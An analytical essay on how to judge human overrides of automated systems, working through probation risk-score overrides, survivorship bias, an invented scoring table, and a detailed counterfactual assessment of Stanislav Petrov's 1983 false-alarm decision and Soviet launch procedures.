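# Scoring the Record of Human Overrides: Survivorship Bias and Counterfactual Judgment

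## What counts as an override, and the ways it can turn out

An override is a person's decision to depart from what an automated system, a score or a fixed rule recommends or would do. Pilots, doctors, drivers, probation officers and soldiers all make such decisions. Many safety arrangements rely on overrides, with a machine handling ordinary cases and a person standing by for the cases it gets wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system.

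It is hard to establish whether the power to override does more good than harm, partly because most people know about it mainly from a few famous successes. Writers most often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

### Actions, warnings and scores

The word "override" covers several different acts, and it is much easier to say what some of them achieved than others.

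Sometimes a person overrules an action that a machine is taking or is about to take, either by stopping it or by doing something else. For example, a driver may steer against a system that is nudging the car back into its lane. Without the override, the machine would have carried on, so what would have happened depends largely on the machine, and engineers can sometimes find out by replaying the situation.

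Overriding a warning by not acting on it is different, because a system that only warns does nothing further by itself. To know what the override prevented, we would have to know what the person would have done if they had believed the warning, and often what several other people would have done after that.

A person can also change a score. In the American federal probation system, officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which combines 15 predictors into a score from 0 to 18 and sorts people into four risk levels. The level guides how closely an officer supervises someone. An officer who thinks the level is wrong may change it with a supervisor's approval. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten studied 58,524 first assessments and found that officers had changed the level in 9.4 percent of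 them. Only about 2 percent of the changes were downward.

Few of these changes rested purely on the officer's judgment. About two-thirds were "policy overrides", which apply to categories of offender named in judicial policy. An officer who moves a sex offender to the highest level departs from the score mostly because another rule recommends it. The remaining "discretionary" overrides, 2.9 percent of all assessments, needed a written reason. In 35 percent of these cases the officer cited substance abuse, even though the instrument already measures it. Others cited location monitoring, which takes up a lot of an officer's time, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that workload was behind some of those decisions. An override is therefore evidence that someone departed from the output, but weaker evidence that they thought the output was mistaken.

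### Being right and making a difference

People who praise or blame an override tend to confuse whether the person's judgment was correct with whether the override changed what happened.

Suppose a hospital computer recommends ten times the proper dose of a drug, and a doctor notices and prescribes the proper one. Her judgment was correct, but if the pharmacist would have caught the error anyway, she made no difference to the patient's outcome. If she instead replaces the wrong dose with an even worse one, she was right about the computer but has harmed the patient. A doctor might also distrust a sensible recommendation for a bad reason, switch to another drug, and so spare the patient an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

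Answering the second question requires a counterfactual, which for an override is what would have happened if the person had gone along with the system. Nobody observes it, because each case happens only once.

The probation figures show how much trouble this causes. Among people whom the instrument rated low-risk and officers moved to the highest level, 4.2 percent were rearrested within a year, compared with 4.0 percent of low-risk people whom officers left in place and 32.0 percent of people rated high-risk from the start. Officers averaged 3.1 contacts a month with or about each person they had moved up, against 1.1 for each low-risk person they had left in place. The officers may have been wrong and the instrument right, or the people they moved up may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested and the closer supervision worked.

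That second reading is possible but strained. Officers also moved people to the highest level from the two middle levels. The rearrest rates for those people were 10.8 and 21.0 percent, against 10.9 and 21.0 percent for people who stayed at the middle levels. Supervision would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly in three separate comparisons. The simpler explanation is that there was little extra danger to begin with. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) returned to the same system and reported no improvement in prediction from the officers' changes. Still, a test of prediction cannot fully settle whether the overrides did any good, because when an officer foresees a crime and prevents it, the arrest data look the same as if there had been no danger.

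### Five results

The categories depend on how an override affected the outcome, not on how well the person reasoned. An override is a **rescue** if the outcome was better than it would have been without the override, a **harmful override** if the outcome was worse, and an **override without effect** if the outcome was the same.

Accepting the system's output also has consequences, though they attract less attention. A **missed override** is a case in which a person accepted an output but overruling it would have led to something better. Any other acceptance is a **correct acceptance**, including the many cases in which overruling the system would have changed nothing.

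Researchers who study how people use AI advice use related terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Over-reliance corresponds roughly to a missed override, and under-reliance to a harmful one.

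The fit is only rough, and the reason is instructive. In the scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, a user first decides alone, then sees the system's advice, then keeps or changes the decision. There are four results:

- The user was right, the advice was wrong, and the user held firm. This is close to a rescue.
- The user was right, the advice was wrong, and the user gave way. This is a missed override.
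- The user was wrong, the advice was right, and the user gave way. This is a correct acceptance.
- The user was wrong, the advice was right, and the user held firm. This is close to a harmful override.

The list has no category for an override that has no effect. In a classification task with a known answer, whether the override was right is itself the outcome. In a hospital or a cockpit, an override can often be right or wrong without changing the outcome, because other people and safeguards also affect what happens.

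The scheme also excludes cases in which the user and the system agree from the start, since nobody can tell whether such a user relied on the advice. This is sensible for measuring reliance, but if both are wrong, the case is still a missed override. Such cases are particularly awkward because no one involved had a doubt to act on.

### Denominators and survivors

Any claim about how often overrides go well needs a denominator: the full number of cases from which the reported ones come. Choosing it is less innocent than it looks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, defines a decision-maker's level of reliance as

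γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ],

which is the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation (*y*ᴬᴵ), given that it differs from a human recommendation (*y*ᴴ). Cases of agreement drop out of the denominator. Someone who wants to know how often people defer to a machine should leave them out. Someone who wants to know how many bad decisions get through should put them back in.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter and can still be seen. The standard illustration comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. His memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, deal with bullet holes that investigators could count only on the planes that came back.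 In one hypothetical example, 400 planes fly out and 359 return, carrying 202 hits. The engines make up 26.9 percent of the planes' area but have only 19.3 percent of the hits, while the fuselage makes up 34.6 percent of the area and has 38.6 percent of the hits. If enemy fire lands in proportion to area, many of the missing engine hits must be on the planes that went down. Wald estimates the chance of surviving a hit to each part by multiplying the overall chance, 0.85, by the part's share of hits divided by its share of area. He gets 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage. The problem is worse with overrides, because nobody may know how many there were in total, whereas Wald's example starts with a known number of planes.

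The calculation requires the number of planes that set out and an independent idea of where hits land, neither of which can be learned from the returning planes alone. Wald explains that if every hit on the returning planes were in one area, the enemy might never have hit anywhere else, or every hit elsewhere might have been fatal, and the damage alone could not show which. (Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence for the drama in popular retellings.) A collection of famous rescues is like the 359 planes with no list of departures. It contains real information, but estimating the value of overriding also requires knowing how many other overrides there were and how they ended.

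### An invented example

Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 decisions. An operator watches it and may overrule any of them, and she overrules 200.

| Result | What the operator did | Outcome, compared with the opposite choice | Cases (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Overrode | Better | 30 |
| Harmful override | Overrode | Worse | 50 |
| Override without effect | Overrode | Same | 120 |
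| Missed override | Accepted | Worse | 100 |
| Correct acceptance | Accepted | Same or better | 9,700 |

How often the operator was right depends on which cases are counted, so an admirer and a critic could each quote a correct figure. Of her 200 overrides, 30 were rescues, or 15 percent. Excluding the overrides that made no difference, 30 of 80 were rescues, or 37.5 percent. The system needed overruling in 130 cases (the 30 she caught and the 100 she missed), and she caught 23 percent of them. In 9,850 of all 10,000 cases, or 98.5 percent, her choice led to an outcome at least as good as the opposite choice would have.

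To judge whether the power to override was worth having, we have to go beyond these figures and compare the outcomes with those of the same system with no operator able to intervene. Without her, the 30 cases she rescued and the 100 she missed would have gone badly, a total of 130. With her, the 50 harmful overrides and the 100 missed cases went badly, a total of 150. If every case matters equally, 20 more cases went badly with the power to override, even though the operator's choices were fine 98.5 percent of the time. The result can reverse if a typical rescue prevents much more harm than a typical harmful override causes.

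Missed overrides cancel out of the comparison because those cases would have gone badly with or without the operator. If she had missed 1,000 cases instead of 100, the share of the system's errors she caught would fall from 23 percent to about 3 percent, and she would look much worse. But the power to override would still produce a net loss of 20, with 1,050 bad outcomes instead of the 1,030 that would have happened without it. Missed overrides matter for deciding whether to train her better or give her better information, since they measure how much a more alert operator could gain. The 120 overrides without effect also cancel out, apart from any time and trouble they took.

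In practice, no one is given such a table. Every row depends on a counterfactual, and some outcomes are more likely than others to become public. An observer who had heard of the 30 rescues but few of the 50 harmful overrides would be sure that the operator was doing more good than harm.

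## What Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 and what it prevented

Historians agree fairly well on what Stanislav Petrov did, but much less on what would have happened if he had acted differently. He was right that the warning was false. Whether his judgment changed anything depends on what his superiors would have done and on Soviet procedures for launching missiles.

### The night of 26 September

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement south-west of Moscow that housed the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. He was covering for a sick colleague that night, according to a case study by Chatham House, a London policy institute. The military had formally accepted the satellite system, Oko ("eye"), for service only in December 1982, writes Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, in a working paper (Podvig (2025),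 *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, but these could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles launched from the United States. The Soviets hoped this would give them up to 30 minutes of warning, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). A computer algorithm processed the satellite data to determine whether they showed a launch, and operators could separately look at the picture from the sensors.

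Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer had registered one missile and rated the report as highly reliable. Within minutes it had reported five launches in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, takes these details from *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov.

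The system automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently up the whole chain to the General Staff, the top military command, so Petrov did not control whether his superiors learned of it. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, then looked at the picture from the sensors and saw nothing to confirm a launch. Petrov telephoned the army command centre and reported that he judged the alarm to be false.

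He later gave several reasons. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a bad year for relations between the two countries, and told a reporter, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that "one would have to be completely crazy" to launch one. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened, and he had no confirmation from radars or telescopes. By the Chatham House account, he was also suspicious because the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, which he doubted was technically possible in those conditions. He also cited a gut feeling.

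According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), Petrov then had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes before it was clear that no missiles were coming.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds above much of that atmosphere could have reflected a bright infrared glint into the sensor. The researchers offered this explanation as a guess, but it fits other evidence. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite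 in a different orbit as a backup, so that it could see the missile fields from two angles.

### What rests on Petrov's word

Most of this story, including the sirens, the order of events in the bunker, and Petrov's reasons and doubts, comes from what he told journalists years later. Chatham House says it drew its timeline mainly from published interviews with him. Podvig, who disputes the popular conclusion more firmly than most, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the events.

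Other sources support the outline. Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet colonel general, described the incident and the commission in his memoirs. A semi-official history of Soviet space defence also mentions the alarm, but dates it to July 1983. Podvig, in a 2022 post on his research site, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, suspects that date is a mistake. He adds that the episode led to a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. So there was an alarm, and the military took it more seriously than most alarms.

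The accounts differ on smaller points. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports five launches after the first, six in total. Chatham House gives the reliability rating as "3", the highest, but Petrov recalled a "probability factor" of two in a 2004 interview.

The disagreement about the visual check matters more. In Podvig's version, the crew looked and the picture did not confirm a launch. In the Chatham House version, bad weather prevented them from checking, so Petrov had no visual evidence either way. An empty picture would be evidence against an attack, so his judgment rested on better information in Podvig's version. He later put the odds that the threat was real at about 50/50, which suggests the picture had not settled the matter for him.

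The accounts also differ on what he did with the alarm. According to BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he decided not to report the launches to his superiors. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but that people seemed to be calling him for more information. If the alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, he could not have kept it from his superiors. They would have had both the computer's warning and his statement that it was wrong.

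### Whether his superiors would have believed the alarm

The claim that Petrov saved the world depends on three premises: his superiors would have believed the alarm if he had not called it false, Soviet leaders would then have acted on it, and they would have done so by launching missiles. Popular accounts often assume all three. BBC News describes nuclear retaliation as the Soviet protocol, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits him with preventing an erroneous retaliatory attack.

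A warning from Petrov's post would have passed through three more command centres before any decision, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The officers there had most of the same reasons for doubt as Petrov. Many operators considered the warning system unreliable, and false alarms had reached the General Staff before, including one in 1978 that the army command centre cancelled about seven minutes before the projected impact.

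Petrov's superiors would also have had radar data. Five real missiles should have appeared on radar about halfway through their flight, so if the radars had still detected nothing after that point, it would have been strong evidence against the satellite report. Lewis and colleagues, who present the incident as a case of near nuclear use, concede that someone higher up might have reached Petrov's conclusion.

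Podvig once went further, writing in 2022 that it was "certain" that the alarm would have been recognised as false at some stage. In the 2025 paper he called this "likely". If it was certain, Petrov's override had no effect and the other premises do not matter. If it was only likely, we also need to know how likely, and what would have followed if nobody had caught the mistake.

"Likely" fits Podvig's evidence better. He notes that nothing indicates the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as a real attack, but in the same paper he describes documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. When so few documents survive or are open to historians, the lack of one showing that a general believed the alarm is weak evidence that no general would have. Podvig had already expressed some of this caution in his 2022 post, where he wrote that "we simply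 don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

If Petrov had said nothing, his superiors would have had an automatic alarm and an officer they could telephone. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had a trained officer's word that the computer was right, which is much harder to dismiss. Someone else might also have been on duty instead. According to Chatham House, Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who occasionally met Petrov, thought Petrov had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final. An officer who had been might well have confirmed the alarm. Any estimate of what Petrov prevented depends on which of these alternatives it assumes, and popular accounts rarely specify one.

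### What acting on the alarm would have meant

Suppose that the General Staff had believed the alarm. Podvig describes the procedure that should have followed.

1. The duty officer at the General Staff would have opened a conference call on a secure network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they would have sent a **preliminary command**. In peacetime the Soviet combat systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
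3. The General Staff would then have waited for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
4. Only after that could the leaders have issued a launch order, and they remained free not to issue one.

Yuri Andropov, the General Secretary in 1983, almost certainly could not have ordered a launch alone. Podvig adds that even after a single nuclear explosion, Soviet leaders might have assumed it was an accident and chosen not to retaliate.

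The preliminary command is the step Soviet leaders could most plausibly have taken by mistake. It did not launch any missiles, and Podvig himself says the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. Leaders who thought the alarm was probably false might still have sent it as a precaution, because without it they risked being killed before they could authorise a response.

The Soviet leadership also had little time. Ivan Yesin, a retired colonel general who in 1983 worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that, judging by exercises, senior leaders needed at least three or four minutes to decide. Missiles from the United States took about 30 minutes to arrive, which left time for a decision and perhaps for radar data to contradict the satellite warning. American Pershing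 II missiles, which Yesin thought could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes, would have left almost no time, but NATO had not yet deployed them in Europe in September 1983.

### Whether the Soviet Union waited for explosions

The claim that nobody would have launched rests mainly on step three, the wait for explosions. **Launch on warning** means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. **Launch under attack** means giving the order after the first explosions, while the attack is still going on. A country can also plan to absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Podvig holds that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, rejected it in favour of retaliation after the attack, and began moving towards launch under attack in the early 1980s.

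Some of Podvig's most direct evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. A post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) reproduces Khromov's handwritten notes on a book about Russian nuclear forces. In them he states that leaders could order a launch under attack only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. When asked whether a General Secretary could have skipped the preliminary command and ordered an immediate launch, Podvig replied that, as he understood it, this was not possible.

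The policy made sense for the Soviet Union. Its radars stood on its own territory and gave too little time for a considered decision, and satellites could confirm an attack but added little time. Soviet leaders also had less reason to fire in a hurry if they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

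Other specialists describe the policy differently. Blair (2014), who had studied nuclear command for decades, wrote that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning". The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly committed to retaliating only after an attack. Podvig agrees that the procedure technically allowed a launch on warning, although he thinks it would have been extremely risky. Officials may not follow the written procedure in a crisis, and no Soviet leader ever had to decide whether to launch under a warning he believed.

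Yesin's interview does not settle whether Soviet leaders planned to launch on warning or wait for explosions. He stressed that he could only speculate, but when asked how Andropov would have responded to a sudden strike, he described him receiving word of a launch and ordering a return strike from a portable terminal. That sounds like launch on warning, but it also fits Podvig's account, because leaders who planned to wait for explosions would still have needed to send the preliminary command before the first warheads reached Moscow. Yesin, remembering the rush, might not have distinguished that command from the launch order in a television interview.

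On balance the evidence favours Podvig. Khromov had inside knowledge, his notes are specific, and they agree with the published work of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer in nuclear command and control. Blair's contrary statement is a brief remark in an essay mainly about other matters. The Chatham House case study presents the night as extremely dangerous and says the false alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. But it also accepts that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, and it does not explain how a policy of waiting for explosions would have produced a launch when there were none.

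### The case that it was close

Podvig did not always think the danger was small. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", named Petrov among the unsung heroes of the Cold War, and described the launch arrangements of the time as unclear. He has learned more since then, and his later account draws on his 2002 interview with Khromov and a 2003 book by Yarynich. Still, his change of mind shows how much the assessment depends on a handful of people who were willing to talk.

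The timing of the alarm also supports the more worried view. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner after ground controllers mistook it for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people aboard. In March President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a space-based missile defence programme. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983.

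Chatham House argues that this fear made a warning more believable than it would have been in a calmer year. Some of the leaders who would have joined the conference call were among the most afraid. Petrov faced the same tension and still thought a surprise attack implausible, which limits the argument. But he had spent weeks debugging the computer and knew its faults much better than a minister woken in the night would have.

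The shooting down of the airliner also suggests that layers of review can't be relied on to catch mistakes. Several people had a chance to notice that the aircraft was civilian. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground treated this as a reason to stop. A nuclear launch involved a very different procedure, but the case shows that a Soviet chain of command under stress could pass a mistake along without correcting it.

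A preliminary command sent in error would have been dangerous even with the rule about explosions in force. It would have made a launch physically possible during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Starting a war this way would have taken a second failure, such as a false report of explosions combined with a communications breakdown. This is improbable, but the same faults or the same panic could have caused several failures at once. The United States might also have noticed the change in Soviet readiness and raised its own. The sparse record makes it hard to rule out any of these possibilities or to estimate how likely they were.

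### Causal contribution

One way to state the disagreement precisely is to ask how much the override changed the probability of the bad outcome. The **causal contribution** of an override is the probability of the bad outcome without it minus the probability with it:

causal contribution = P(war without Petrov's report) − P(war with Petrov's report).

No one can observe whether Petrov prevented a war, and the measure does not require anyone to decide. It also allows for the possibility that he greatly reduced a small risk.

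Without his report, war would have followed only if several things had happened in sequence. The first probability is therefore the product of each step's probability, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The figures below come from no historical source and only illustrate how far two reasonable people might differ.

| Step, given the steps before it | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
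|---|---|---|
| The early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces believe the alarm | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The General Staff and the leaders believe it too | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The leaders send the preliminary command | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Missiles are launched although nothing has exploded | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| All four steps | 0.00005, or 0.005% | 0.04, or 4% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that Petrov's report reduced the risk to zero. He then lowered the probability of a full nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points on the lower estimate and 4 percentage points on the higher one. If such a war would have killed a billion people, he saved 50,000 lives in expectation on the lower estimate and 40 million on the higher.

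These two results differ by a factor of 800. The last step accounts for a factor of 20, more than any other, which is why the argument about launch on warning matters so much. Someone who accepts every other number in the higher column but thinks Soviet leaders would almost certainly have waited for explosions would replace 0.2 with 0.01, which lowers the causal contribution to 0.2 percent, or 2 million expected lives.

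The table also shows the effect of Podvig's move from "certain" to "likely". Only "certain", taken literally, means that Petrov removed no risk of nuclear war. In the higher column, the chance that everyone above Petrov believes the alarm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the chance that somebody recognises it as false is 75 percent, which most people would call likely. A reader could therefore accept Podvig's 2025 wording and still think that Petrov removed a 4 percent risk, if they disagreed with Podvig about the later steps.

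A person who cannot choose between the columns should weight both estimates by their probability instead of adopting the more probable one. Suppose she gives the lower estimate a 90 percent chance of being right and the higher one 10 percent. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.4 percent, which is roughly 4 million expected lives. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, which she thinks is probably wrong. This properly follows from taking a small chance of an enormous loss seriously, but it also means the answer depends heavily on numbers nobody can check.

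The assumption that his report removed all the risk is too generous. He could not cancel the alarm directly, and his superiors could have disregarded his report. If the report lowered the first probability in the higher column only from 0.5 to 0.1, a risk of 0.8 percent would have remained and his contribution would be 3.2 percent. A different counterfactual could raise the estimate. If the alternative was an officer who confirmed the attack, the first probability in the lower column might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the contribution would rise from 0.005 to 0.025 percent. These figures do not divide credit between Petrov and the other safeguards.

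### The other mistake he could have made

Petrov could also have erred by dismissing a real attack. Under the policy of waiting, Soviet leaders did not intend to fire before the first explosions, and they expected enough weapons to survive for a response. If they had relied on launch on warning, a wrong dismissal might have left their missiles in the silos until American warheads destroyed them. The radars would also have raised an alarm some minutes after the satellites, so a mistaken report from Petrov would have taken away only part of the leaders' warning time.

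Dismissing a real warning might have prevented any organised retaliation. The reserve command post could act only if living leaders had already sent the preliminary command, and a strike could have killed them before they sent it. Whether this would have been a loss is debatable, since retaliation would have killed many millions more people, though Soviet planners certainly regarded it as one. This scenario was less likely for missiles from the United States, because the radar warning should still have left time for a short call.

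The policy that makes Petrov's rescue look smaller also made his decision less dangerous than it seemed, because other safeguards could have caught either error. Petrov does not seem to have felt protected. He told BBC News he knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he had made one. Still, in a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, he said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

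## Why rescues are recorded and other overrides are not

For about ten years, almost nobody outside the Soviet military knew what Petrov had done. The story came out because a retired general decided to talk about it and journalists thought it worth repeating. Most overrides never become public, and some kinds become public much more often than others.

### Secrecy and incentives

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on studying the risk of nuclear war, Andrew Bennett points out that people involved in near misses have incentives to underreport them and occasionally to exaggerate them. Surgeons and pilots have these incentives too, but nuclear forces have an extra reason to keep quiet, because an honest account of a false alarm might show an adversary how the warning and launch procedures work.

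Bennett counts thirteen well-documented contexts in which accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons was a real possibility. Most of them involve the United States, which has had nuclear weapons the longest and has declassified the most documents. Historians know about the Soviet cases from American intelligence and from memoirs that participants published after the Soviet Union collapsed. They know least about the other nuclear states. Bennett therefore treats the known cases as a lower bound. His list omits Petrov's alarm, probably the most famous case of all.

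His criteria include a false alarm only if it reached high-level leaders or caused forces to go on higher alert. They exclude one that an officer dismisses at his own desk without anyone above him hearing of it. This is a sensible way to measure nuclear danger, but it leaves out the overrides that worked fastest. The same problem affects Podvig's view that historians probably know about the most serious Soviet incidents. He may well be right, but an incident can stay minor because somebody overruled a machine early.

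Secrecy can also create false trends. American accidents with nuclear weapons seem to have become rarer as the United States kept fewer bombers on alert and modernised its weapons. Bennett notes that this decline may be real, or it may appear only because the government has declassified the older accidents and not the recent ones.

One probable case of exaggeration comes from Russia. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his portable nuclear terminal to confer with his commanders. Podvig found no disinterested and knowledgeable source that confirmed this, and cites some evidence that Yeltsin saw the terminal demonstrated only on the day after the alarm. If so, Yeltsin claimed a part in the near miss that he did not have.

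### How Petrov's story became public

The Soviet military had little reason to celebrate Petrov, and the investigators focused on a software fault and an incomplete log rather than the rescue. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports his recollection that Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence forces, praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened, although he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He was not surprised that he received no award, because if he had, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the faulty system.

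The Independent's 2017 obituary of Petrov, which came from the Washington Post, contrasts him with Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer. Perroots chose not to respond to Soviet military preparations during a NATO exercise in November 1983. He won praise and later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. One likely reason for the difference in treatment is that Perroots's decision did not embarrass his own side, while Petrov's exposed a fault in a system that influential people had designed.

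Accounts disagree about when the story came out. The National Park Service page on Petrov says that people outside the Soviet military did not know it until the late 1990s, and the obituary also dates wide attention to those years. But *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from PIR Center, a Russian nuclear policy institute, traces the first public mention to a 1993 interview with Votintsev, and Podvig cites articles Votintsev published in a Russian military history journal the same year. The story probably appeared first in specialist Russian publications and took several years to reach everyone else.

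Nobody ever formally declassified the incident, and Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told PIR Center that nobody had ever ordered it classified. People understood that such matters were restricted, and in the 1990s Votintsev decided that enough time had passed. Public knowledge of the world's best-known override therefore depended on the collapse of a government and on Votintsev's willingness to talk.

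Petrov did not seek the attention. The obituary repeats an account by the Danish film director Peter Anthony, in which a Pravda reporter knocked on the family's door and told Petrov's wife, Raisa, that her husband had saved the world. She had thought he was a pilot. Petrov, afraid that someone was testing him, slammed the door and told her the reporter was lying.

After that his fame grew quickly. He spoke to the Washington Post in 1999. A peace magazine published *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), whose title put his decision at the centre. According to The Moscow Times (2017), he received a crystal statuette at the United Nations in 2006, inscribed to "the man who prevented a nuclear war", and the Dresden peace prize in 2013. A documentary followed in 2014 and a posthumous Future of Life Award in 2018. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested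 in doing good effectively, has a page on Petrov that repeats a description of his choice as "the most important decision of all time".

Petrov's story gives journalists a named man, a clear danger and a happy ending. Retelling can also make it more dramatic. Reporters called Petrov the man at the red button. In one interview he described such a button, under a metal cap with a lead seal, but said that its wires were not connected to anything. Lata says there was never a red button at Serpukhov-15. The PIR Center article notes that Petrov also gave varying accounts of what the operators watching the satellite picture contributed and of why he left the army, and treats this as embellishment.

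That judgment is too harsh. The article calls the night an "ordinary routine moment", which is hard to reconcile with a special commission that reported to the defence minister, and it relies heavily on letters from one retired general. People who tell reporters the same story for twenty years often change the details, but it is reasonable to suspect that the details reporters like best are the ones that survive. Podvig, who helped publicize the incident, made a similar point in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022): "who doesn't like a good story about avoiding an apocalypse?" Petrov seems to have resisted that version. His son told DW, the German broadcaster, that his father "was always surprised that people were making a hero out of him".

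### What investigators call an override

When an override ends badly in public view, investigators usually write about it at length but rarely file it as an override. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, a valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators, misled by an instrument into thinking the system was getting too full, sharply reduced the flow, and about half the core melted. Later that year, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. It also blamed their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

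This override was harmful because people stopped a machine that was doing the right thing, and an official inquiry even described what would have happened if they had not. Yet most people who have heard of the accident know it as a case of operator error, a category that also includes slips, forgotten steps and failures to overrule a machine that was wrong. To find the harmful overrides in a collection of accident reports, a researcher would have to reread each one and work out what the machine would have done if people had left it alone.

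The Soviet false alarm of 13 January 1978 shows the same problem on a smaller scale. While a senior Communist Party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East, the unit's commander demonstrated the combat computer in training mode without notifying his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Podvig classes this as a procedural violation, a term that covers both knowingly breaking the notification rule, which would be an override that caused a dangerous alarm, and forgetting to give notice, which would not be an override. Officers at the army command centre correctly overruled the system's warning and cancelled the alarm. Podvig's account names neither them nor the commander.

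In March 1979 the Soviet system made a similar mistake when it processed an American missile trajectory that operators used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the retaliatory launch procedure. Podvig found both in a 2003 Russian history of missile defence, and describes the second in one sentence.

A comparable American failure in the same year is much better known. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a call on 9 November 1979 woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of a Soviet missile attack. He was about to telephone Carter when the warning turned out to be false, apparently because of a routine computer test. Declassified papers document this alarm and others from 1979 and 1980. Those records, and the story of a famous official woken by a phone call, may help explain why the incident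 is so well known.

Overrides that make no difference usually leave no trace. If a doctor rejects a computer's recommendation and chooses an equally good drug, the patient's notes show a prescription and a recovery, and nobody has a reason to investigate. The exceptions are organisations that require people to document every departure from a recommendation, such as the American probation service.

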